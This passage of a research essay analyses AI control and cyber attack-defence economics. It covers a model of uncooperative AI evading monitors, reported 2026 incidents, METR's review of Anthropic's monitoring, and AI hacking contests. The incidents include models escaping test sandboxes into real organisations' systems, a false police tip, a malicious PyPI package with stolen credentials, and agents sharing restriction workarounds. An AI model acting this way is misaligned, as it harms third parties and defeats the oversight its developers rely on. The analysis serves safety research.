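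Lohn's models hold the detection rate fixed during an attack. Over months or years the rate may change, because AI systems help build the monitors for the next generation of AI, and some may instead work on evading those monitors. EleutherAI's 2026 model represents this by dividing the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative pools. Uncooperative labour is work that thorough later audits would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to make successor systems misbehave too. Labour is classified by task, so a single AI system can contribute to both pools.

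Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour and w the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so it needs no forecast of how fast AI will develop. A prime after a quantity means its change while AI labour grows 2.7-fold.

1. Humans and cooperative AI accidentally turn a fraction l of their effort into uncooperative AI, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative AI also reproduces itself at a rate g, where 1 means as effectively as cooperative AI. Together they would produce G = l(1 − q + w) + gq.
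2. Developers have fixed a fraction f of all the ways AI misbehaves, which removes fG from uncooperative production. Retraining turns 30% of this into cooperative work, and filters simply discard the other 70%. Total production is therefore P = 1 − q + w + gq − 0.7fG.
3. The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new production: q′ = 1.75 × ((1 − f)G/P − q). Meanwhile AI labour grows and human labour doesn't, so w′ = −w.
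4. The fraction fixed is f = X/(B + X + E), where B is the stock of problems that developers have documented but not fixed, X the stock they have fixed, and E the stock that their monitors miss. Each is measured per unit of AI labour.
5. These stocks change according to B′ = v(1 − q + w)/P − ρB − B, X′ = ρB − X, and E′ = c + avq/P − E. Here v is the productivity of monitoring work, ρ is the speed of repair, and c represents the new blind spots that come with more AI. The advantage of evasion over monitoring is a.

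These equations use EleutherAI's central assumption that humans and AI have the same leakage rate and are equally good at monitoring. The last term in each line of step 5 is there because a fixed stock covers less as AI labour grows.

The central estimate starts with q at 5%, w at 5, l at 6.2%, g at 1, ρ at 1.27 and a at 2. Monitors detect half of all misbehaviour, and developers have fixed 28% of it. These values give a G of 0.42, which fixes reduce to 0.30. That is 5% of total production of 5.9, the same as the starting value of q, so the uncooperative share is stable for now.

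As AI takes over the work, w falls towards zero and uncooperative AI's reproduction of itself accounts for more of total production. If developers continued to fix 28% of misbehaviour, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16%. But uncooperative AI also works on evasion, which lowers the fraction developers fix to about 19%, so the share settles at about 25%.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, though it concedes that the exact line is arbitrary. A 25% share means three cooperative units for each uncooperative one, and a 10% share means nine. The central path crosses the 10% line when AI does ten times as much work as humans, roughly 1.4 years after AI and humans do equal amounts if recent growth continues. The table shows which single changes would keep the share below 10%.

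| Quantity | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative AI | About 30% less effective than that of cooperative AI |
| Monitoring, through more effort or a natural advantage | About 3 times as productive |
| Speed of repair | About 6 times as fast |

Faster repair has sharply diminishing returns. Even instant repair would leave about 8% of AI labour uncooperative, because developers can't fix problems they haven't seen. Improving the human part of the work makes no lasting difference, since AI labour eventually outweighs it.

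### Whether a rising share would be visible

When EleutherAI varied the uncertain parameters, 35% of the simulated worlds stayed below the 10% line. Observed misbehaviour partly predicted which ones. If misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI labour matched human labour, the chance of staying below the line was 60%, compared with 29% if it was higher. When AI labour reached five times human labour, the corresponding chances were 79% and 22%.

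A sudden rise in misbehaviour is easier to spot than a gradual one. New uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways of evading monitors, so observed misbehaviour jumps before the monitors start to miss it. A gradual rise may cause no such jump. In the simulations, every good path had a matching bad path, and observed misbehaviour on the two never differed by more than two percentage points. Monitoring can therefore prove that something is wrong, but not that the aligned share is safe.

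Audits of older models could show how much the original monitors missed. EleutherAI found that newer versions of an automated audit tended to report more misbehaviour in the same Anthropic models. If later audits stop finding anything new, their result should be close to the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Developers would have to keep old models and the tasks and tools they worked with, and the estimate would come late.

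The main weakness of the forecast is how EleutherAI interprets today's misbehaviour. It takes an observed rate of 2.5%, based on OpenAI's monitoring for deception and Google DeepMind's sabotage tests, and doubles it, assuming that monitors catch half. It then assumes that all of this misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to later systems, which it admits is not true today. If only a tenth spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%, so this second assumption alone determines whether the central path is dangerous.

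There is also little evidence that cooperative and uncooperative AI reproduce equally well. This assumption rests partly on the strategy-stealing assumption and shares its problems. Other simplifications could make the forecast too optimistic. It treats leakage as constant, although more capable AI may be harder to align, and it leaves out fixes that hit cooperative work by mistake. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary moderately over time, the fraction of safe worlds fell from 35% to between 25% and 29%.

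The model also leaves out much of what could happen after the share passes 10%, including any emergency response by governments or companies and any attempt by uncooperative AI to attack or capture the cooperative pool. A 25% share is also not the same as a hostile alliance with a quarter of the world's AI, because much of that labour might be unrelated shortcuts and deceptions by otherwise useful systems. Counting all of these as A in the formula for R would overstate the danger. The model is more useful for showing what developers should measure than for predicting a particular share.

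### How long detection took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 141,006 test runs included three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to solve hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

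Anthropic's review began on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Most of the delay therefore came from not looking sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

The search had also missed some transcripts. In a September assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed until August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, the model tried repeatedly to abandon an exercise that had become impossible. When it couldn't, it broke into a third party's machine and gained administrator access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The reviewer may have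 shared some blind spots with the systems it reviewed, since they were all versions of Claude.

A less serious case took more than two months to come to light. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide while practising on web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it.

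| Incident | Date | Delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three reported in July | April | About three months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 72 days until Anthropic found it |
| Malicious software package | Not stated | About an hour until its removal |

The seven-month delay is as long as the aligned side has in the opening illustration. It didn't give the models more capacity, because each run ended after about 10 to 34 hours, but it shows how long a developer can overlook a serious event in its own records.

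The malicious package, by contrast, was detected quickly, but still too late. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. How fast detection needs to be depends on how quickly an attack does its damage.

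Anthropic later tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated the situation as one. These results suggest that the monitors could catch the same behaviour if it recurred, but Anthropic ran the tests already knowing what to look for.

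Human investigators had a similar problem. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' explanation that they thought the real internet was part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Detection therefore requires someone to judge correctly what the AI was doing, as well as to find the transcript.

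The incidents are poor evidence about an AI that is trying to hide, which would presumably be harder to find. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or escape oversight, and no coordination between agents. The models also ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often ordinary users' AI would do the same. Siddik (2026) points out in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account establishes how often such incidents recur.

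Siddik also reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safety filters of commercial AI models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The filters were meant to limit misuse, but they made a quick response harder by reducing the fraction of aligned AI that the defender could use.

Another case from 2026 did involve coordination. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. They had used the site during a web research task to share answers and ways around their restrictions. This makes Lohn's assumption that attackers keep what they learn to themselves look doubtful for AI. It also supports his reason for that assumption, because outsiders read the agents' public messages.

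### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic judges the danger from misalignment in its models to be low. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It is less confident that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if that claim were wrong, calling this only "somewhat likely".

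METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

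If the risk is low because models have limited capability, it will rise as they improve unless monitoring improves too. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. In Lohn's terms, the detection rate is zero in the deployments Anthropic doesn't monitor and unknown for subtle or diffuse misbehaviour in the rest.

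Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its monitors but did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

Later reviews may have more evidence to draw on. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR has also agreed to investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Those transcripts could reveal misbehaviour that the company's own scans missed.

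## What measurements of attack and defence by AI show

Every calculation of the required superiority factor, R, depends on the attack advantage, k, and so far k has been assumed. To measure it, researchers would have to record what each side spends and how often the defence holds, then repeat the contest at other ratios of spending. They do not appear to have done this in any published test of AI. Most tests let an AI attack a defence that never changes, which shows what an attack costs but not how much defence would have stopped it.

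### Contests between AI agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, came closest to an even fight. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking, as follows:

1. Two teams each received an identical machine with security weaknesses.
2. Each team ran two AI agents, both based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One attacked the other team's machine while the other protected its own.
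3. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine. The attacking agent knew only its target's network address.
4. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its services went down.

The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

| What counts as success | Teams out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
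| Defender patches and keeps services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and no attacker gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a weakness about twice as often as attackers got in, a statistically significant difference. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched something failed to keep their services fully available, and a company needs its website to keep working after a patch. Under the two stricter definitions of defence, the difference from the attackers' success rate was no longer significant.

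Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak because 46 results are too few to rule out a large difference. Attackers succeeded 4 percentage points more often than defenders who had to keep services running. A 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 points in the attackers' favour.

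The stricter definitions also count some successful defences as failures. In one match, neither team found a weakness in its own machine, neither attacker got in, and all services stayed up. Under these definitions, both teams failed to defend because they had patched nothing. R depends on how often attackers fail to get in, which happened on 33 of the 46 machines (72%).

That figure gives a rough value for k. If one agent on each side counts as equal capacity, D/A is 1, and k^r in the contest formula is 0.283/0.717, or 0.39. So k is 0.39 if the decisiveness, r, is 1, and 0.73 if r is 3, either of which would favour the defence.

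There are good reasons not to use these values elsewhere. Every machine had a defending agent, so we can't tell which machines held because of the defence and which ones these attackers couldn't have entered anyway. Only one team in 46 gained full control of its target. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models are far better at hacking. The agents also had instructions not to knock services offline, which real attackers often do. Because every match had the same ratio of attackers to defenders, the results can't determine k and r separately.

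### A network that fell for $168

By late 2026, AI models had become much better at attacking networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the government, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest to date. Unlike the small, weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview had first beaten in April, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. In the table, the number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

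| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attacks, so money is no longer much of an obstacle for anyone who has access to such a model without safeguards.

The test still gives no value for R. The defence lost every time, which shows only that R is higher than the ratio in the test, and nobody knows that ratio. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure. If that work cost $500,000, the defence cost about 3,000 times as much as one attack. But if 1,000 companies copied the design at no further cost, each company's share would be only about three times the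 cost of an attack. The result could therefore mean that R is above 3,000 or only above 3, depending on how many networks share the design.

Several conditions also made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts.
- A standard Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
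- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials.

The Jakarta Post reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might improve them. That is a fair description of what the models can do, but not of their chance of success against a real company with a security team.

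In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Nor does it show that AI could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

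The faster live defenders noticed an intruder, the more they would have helped. In Lohn's delay model, if defenders take 24 hours on average to notice an intruder, an attack lasting 42.6 hours has a 17% chance of finishing undetected, while one lasting 15.4 hours has a 53% chance. If they take 11 days on average, the chances are 85% and 94%. Against defenders who notice intruders quickly, the newer model's speed would therefore matter more than its lower price. The test didn't measure whether a model would have to work more slowly to avoid detection.

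### Proofs that software is safe

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in checking software, used AI for defence by proving security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. A proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions, whereas testing tries many inputs but can miss the one that an attacker finds.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes the method:

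1. Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into exact mathematical statements of what the code must never do.
2. It wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library, satisfy those statements.
3. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.
4. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version safe.

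The project found hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. Its proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that formal verification used to be impractical for most projects because it took experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

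The cost of a proof doesn't rise with the number of attacks. If proving a library safe costs $10,000 and each attempt to attack it costs $168, the proof costs as much as about 60 attempts. So k is about 1 if the attacker makes 60 attempts and 0.1 if it makes 600. This is the most favourable case for the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, in which the defender has made a point completely safe.

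However, a proof protects only against the failures it describes. Current proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how an application should behave, and that its designers can't foresee everything that may go wrong once people use it. The extra access in AISI's test came from a router configuration error, which a proof about a library's code can't prevent.

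An attacker can also choose another route, so proofs may reduce R by much less than you would expect from the fall in k for one kind of flaw. Proofs will matter more once the same effort covers passwords, permissions and network settings, or once other defences have made those routes harder to use.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Proofs are new, and most defenders still find flaws and fix them one at a time. As Project Glasswing showed, repair is now the slow step. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives figures for a search that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects. By 22 May, the counts were:

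| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed | 97 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the flaws Anthropic reported, partly because many of the reports were recent. The outside firms confirmed 91% of the possible flaws they reviewed, but these were probably among the best candidates, so the confirmation rate for the other 21,000 may be lower.

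Sorting the flaws by severity also takes work. Of 27 published flaws for which ratings could be compared, the model rated eight as critical, but independent review upheld only one of those ratings. A maintainer who follows the model's ratings may fix harmless flaws first. An attacker has less need to sort accurately, because it can stop at the first flaw that works.

According to the same article, finding a flaw worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars. Anthropic also turned a known flaw in Linux into a working attack for less than $2,000. If finding a flaw costs either side $3,000, exploiting it costs the attacker another $2,000, and writing and checking a patch costs the defender $1,000, then the attacker spends $5,000 and the defender $4,000, so k is 0.8. This assumes that users' computers install the patch automatically. If 1,000 organisations must each spend $500 to install it, the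 defence costs $504,000 and k is about 100.

The cost of installation therefore matters much more in this example than the cost of finding flaws, which AI has reduced most. Cheaper searching could even increase k. If AI made searching free for both sides, the attacker would pay $2,000 and the defender $501,000, so k would rise to about 250.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because the change shows them where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release. An attacker who waits for the patch doesn't have to search for the flaw. In the example with automatic installation, this lowers the attacker's cost from $5,000 to $1,000 and raises k from 0.8 to 4 until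 the update arrives.

Companies seem to recognise the problem. In a July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, which Help Net Security also reports, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing their software suppliers was that they detected more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection.

### Organisations that barely defend themselves

Many organisations would be slow to install a patch even if it were free. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours. In the same survey, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

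The paper argues that neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they chose targets that would pay well and ignored most of the rest. AI changes this by making each attack cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of earning $20,000, so its expected gain is $2,000. A human team whose labour costs $10,000 won't attempt it, but an attacker who can use AI for $168 will. Attacking 1,000 such companies would cost $168,000 and bring in about $2 million.

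In this example, k has not changed. The defence is as hard to break as before, but more attacks are worth making, so misaligned capacity, A, grows. A misaligned AI that needs money and computing power could get both from poorly defended companies, even if it could never break into a well-defended one. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can enter real organisations' systems without their owners noticing.

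Defenders often respond late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* finds that companies tend to increase spending sharply only after a successful attack. It also points out that worldwide security spending, forecast at $213 billion for 2025, is very uneven. An average across all organisations is therefore a poor guide to how much the weakest ones need. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. In an assessment of threats up to 2027, the NCSC considers it almost certain that a divide will open between systems that keep up with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't.

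Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, conclude that AI hacking agents favour attackers in the short term, partly because attack costs less than defence. They expect that the same technology may eventually give more people access to good defence. Their argument is based on the economics of security rather than on measurements, but the figures on slow repair are consistent with it.

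### How long defenders have before attackers catch up

The companies that own the most capable models can monitor their use and block hackers. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. If open-weight models are less capable, defenders have some time to use the best models before attackers get unrestricted access to equally good ones.

Two organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the same range for October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek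 V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

A few months' difference in the lag matters because patches spread slowly. Suppose defenders publish a patch on the day the best closed model finds a flaw, and half of the remaining systems install it every 100 days. Then 43% of systems are still exposed after four months, 25% after six and a half months, and 12% after ten months. Lee's result suggests that even these figures are optimistic for open-source software, because an open-weight model can exploit a flaw it couldn't have found once the patch shows where to look.

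Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker with a small budget can therefore do a lot of simple work. But the saving applies only to tasks that the cheaper model can do, and on a long simulated attack DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier.

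The lag limits how long a defender can rely on better technology. It doesn't determine k, because defenders can use cheap models too. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models to catch up in 2027 with the two OpenAI models AISI tested. Once they do, the safeguards on OpenAI's own models will no longer protect companies that haven't strengthened their networks.

### Why biology is harder to measure

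The case for a large attack advantage is often strongest in biology, but it rests on much less measurement there. Otto and SammyDMartin judge that attack has a strong advantage in biology, but they describe this judgment as speculative. Nobody can run repeated contests between people who release pathogens and people who try to contain them.

Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits how many people could misuse one, while an AI hacking agent costs very little to use or copy. This suggests fewer attackers in biology than in hacking. But it doesn't make k small, because k also depends on what it costs to stop a pathogen once somebody has made one.

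The cost of stopping a pathogen may hardly depend on what the attacker spent. Suppose a country must spend $10 billion on air filters, tests and vaccines to contain a disease. That defence would cost 100,000 times as much as a $100,000 attack, but only 1,000 times as much as a $10 million one, so a single value of k would be misleading here. The same equipment may also stop many other diseases, so its cost per threat could be much lower.

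A biological defence can also fail abruptly if one part of it works less well than expected. Buterin's proposed 18-fold reduction in the spread of disease would stop an outbreak in which each carrier would otherwise infect 15 people. If cleaner air halved transmission instead of cutting it to a quarter, the reduction would be only ninefold. Each carrier would then infect about 1.7 others, and the outbreak would grow.

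Researchers can safely measure parts of this defence, such as how much air filters reduce infections, how soon screening detects an unfamiliar virus, and how fast factories can produce a vaccine. These measurements could show whether a defence would contain a disease with given properties. Researchers don't know how much easier AI makes it to create such a disease, and an experiment that measured this fully would be dangerous.

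### An experiment that would measure k

Cybersecurity is the easiest place to do better, because researchers can repeat a contest as often as they can afford. A useful experiment would combine a realistic network like AISI's with live defenders like those in the Hack The Box matches, and would vary how much computing power each side has:

1. Fix the goal, such as keeping an attacker from controlling a network for 48 hours while its services stay up.
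2. Give the attackers a fixed budget and the defenders an equal one, and record how often the defence holds.
3. Repeat the contest with other ratios of defence to attack, including some matches with no active defence.
4. Fit the contest formula to the results to estimate k and r.

Suppose the defence holds 25% of the time when the budgets are equal and 75% of the time when the defenders' budget is three times the attackers'. Tripling the budget ratio then raises the odds of holding from 1/3 to 3, a factor of 3², so r is 2. An even chance requires a ratio of √3, so k is about 1.7. R is then 5.2 for a 90% chance of holding and 17 for a 99% chance.

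These estimates would need many matches. With 50 at each ratio, r could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.8, which puts R for a 99% chance between about 9 and 85. With 500 at each ratio, the range for R narrows to about 13 to 24. If the attackers spend $168 a match, computing power for both sides would cost about $500,000 for 1,000 matches, which a government or a large AI company could easily afford.

The figure for 99% would still be an extrapolation from contests that the defence often lost. A rare flaw shared by all the defenders might not appear in those matches, but could make 99% impossible at any ratio. The researchers could confirm the figure directly only if the defence won about 300 matches in a row at the ratio the formula recommends. They would also need to test defenders built on different models from each other, and defenders built on the same model as the attacker.

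They should then multiply both budgets by ten and rerun the matches. If the defence held equally often, the ratio form of the contest formula would be a reasonable guide to larger conflicts. If the results changed, R would depend on the size of the conflict as well as the ratio, as it does in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

According to Mathur, AISI's next version of Zero Energy will isolate parts of the network more strongly and start the models both outside and inside the network. This will help measure separately how hard it is to get in and how hard it is to take control afterwards. Adding defending agents with different budgets would make it possible to test R on the same network.
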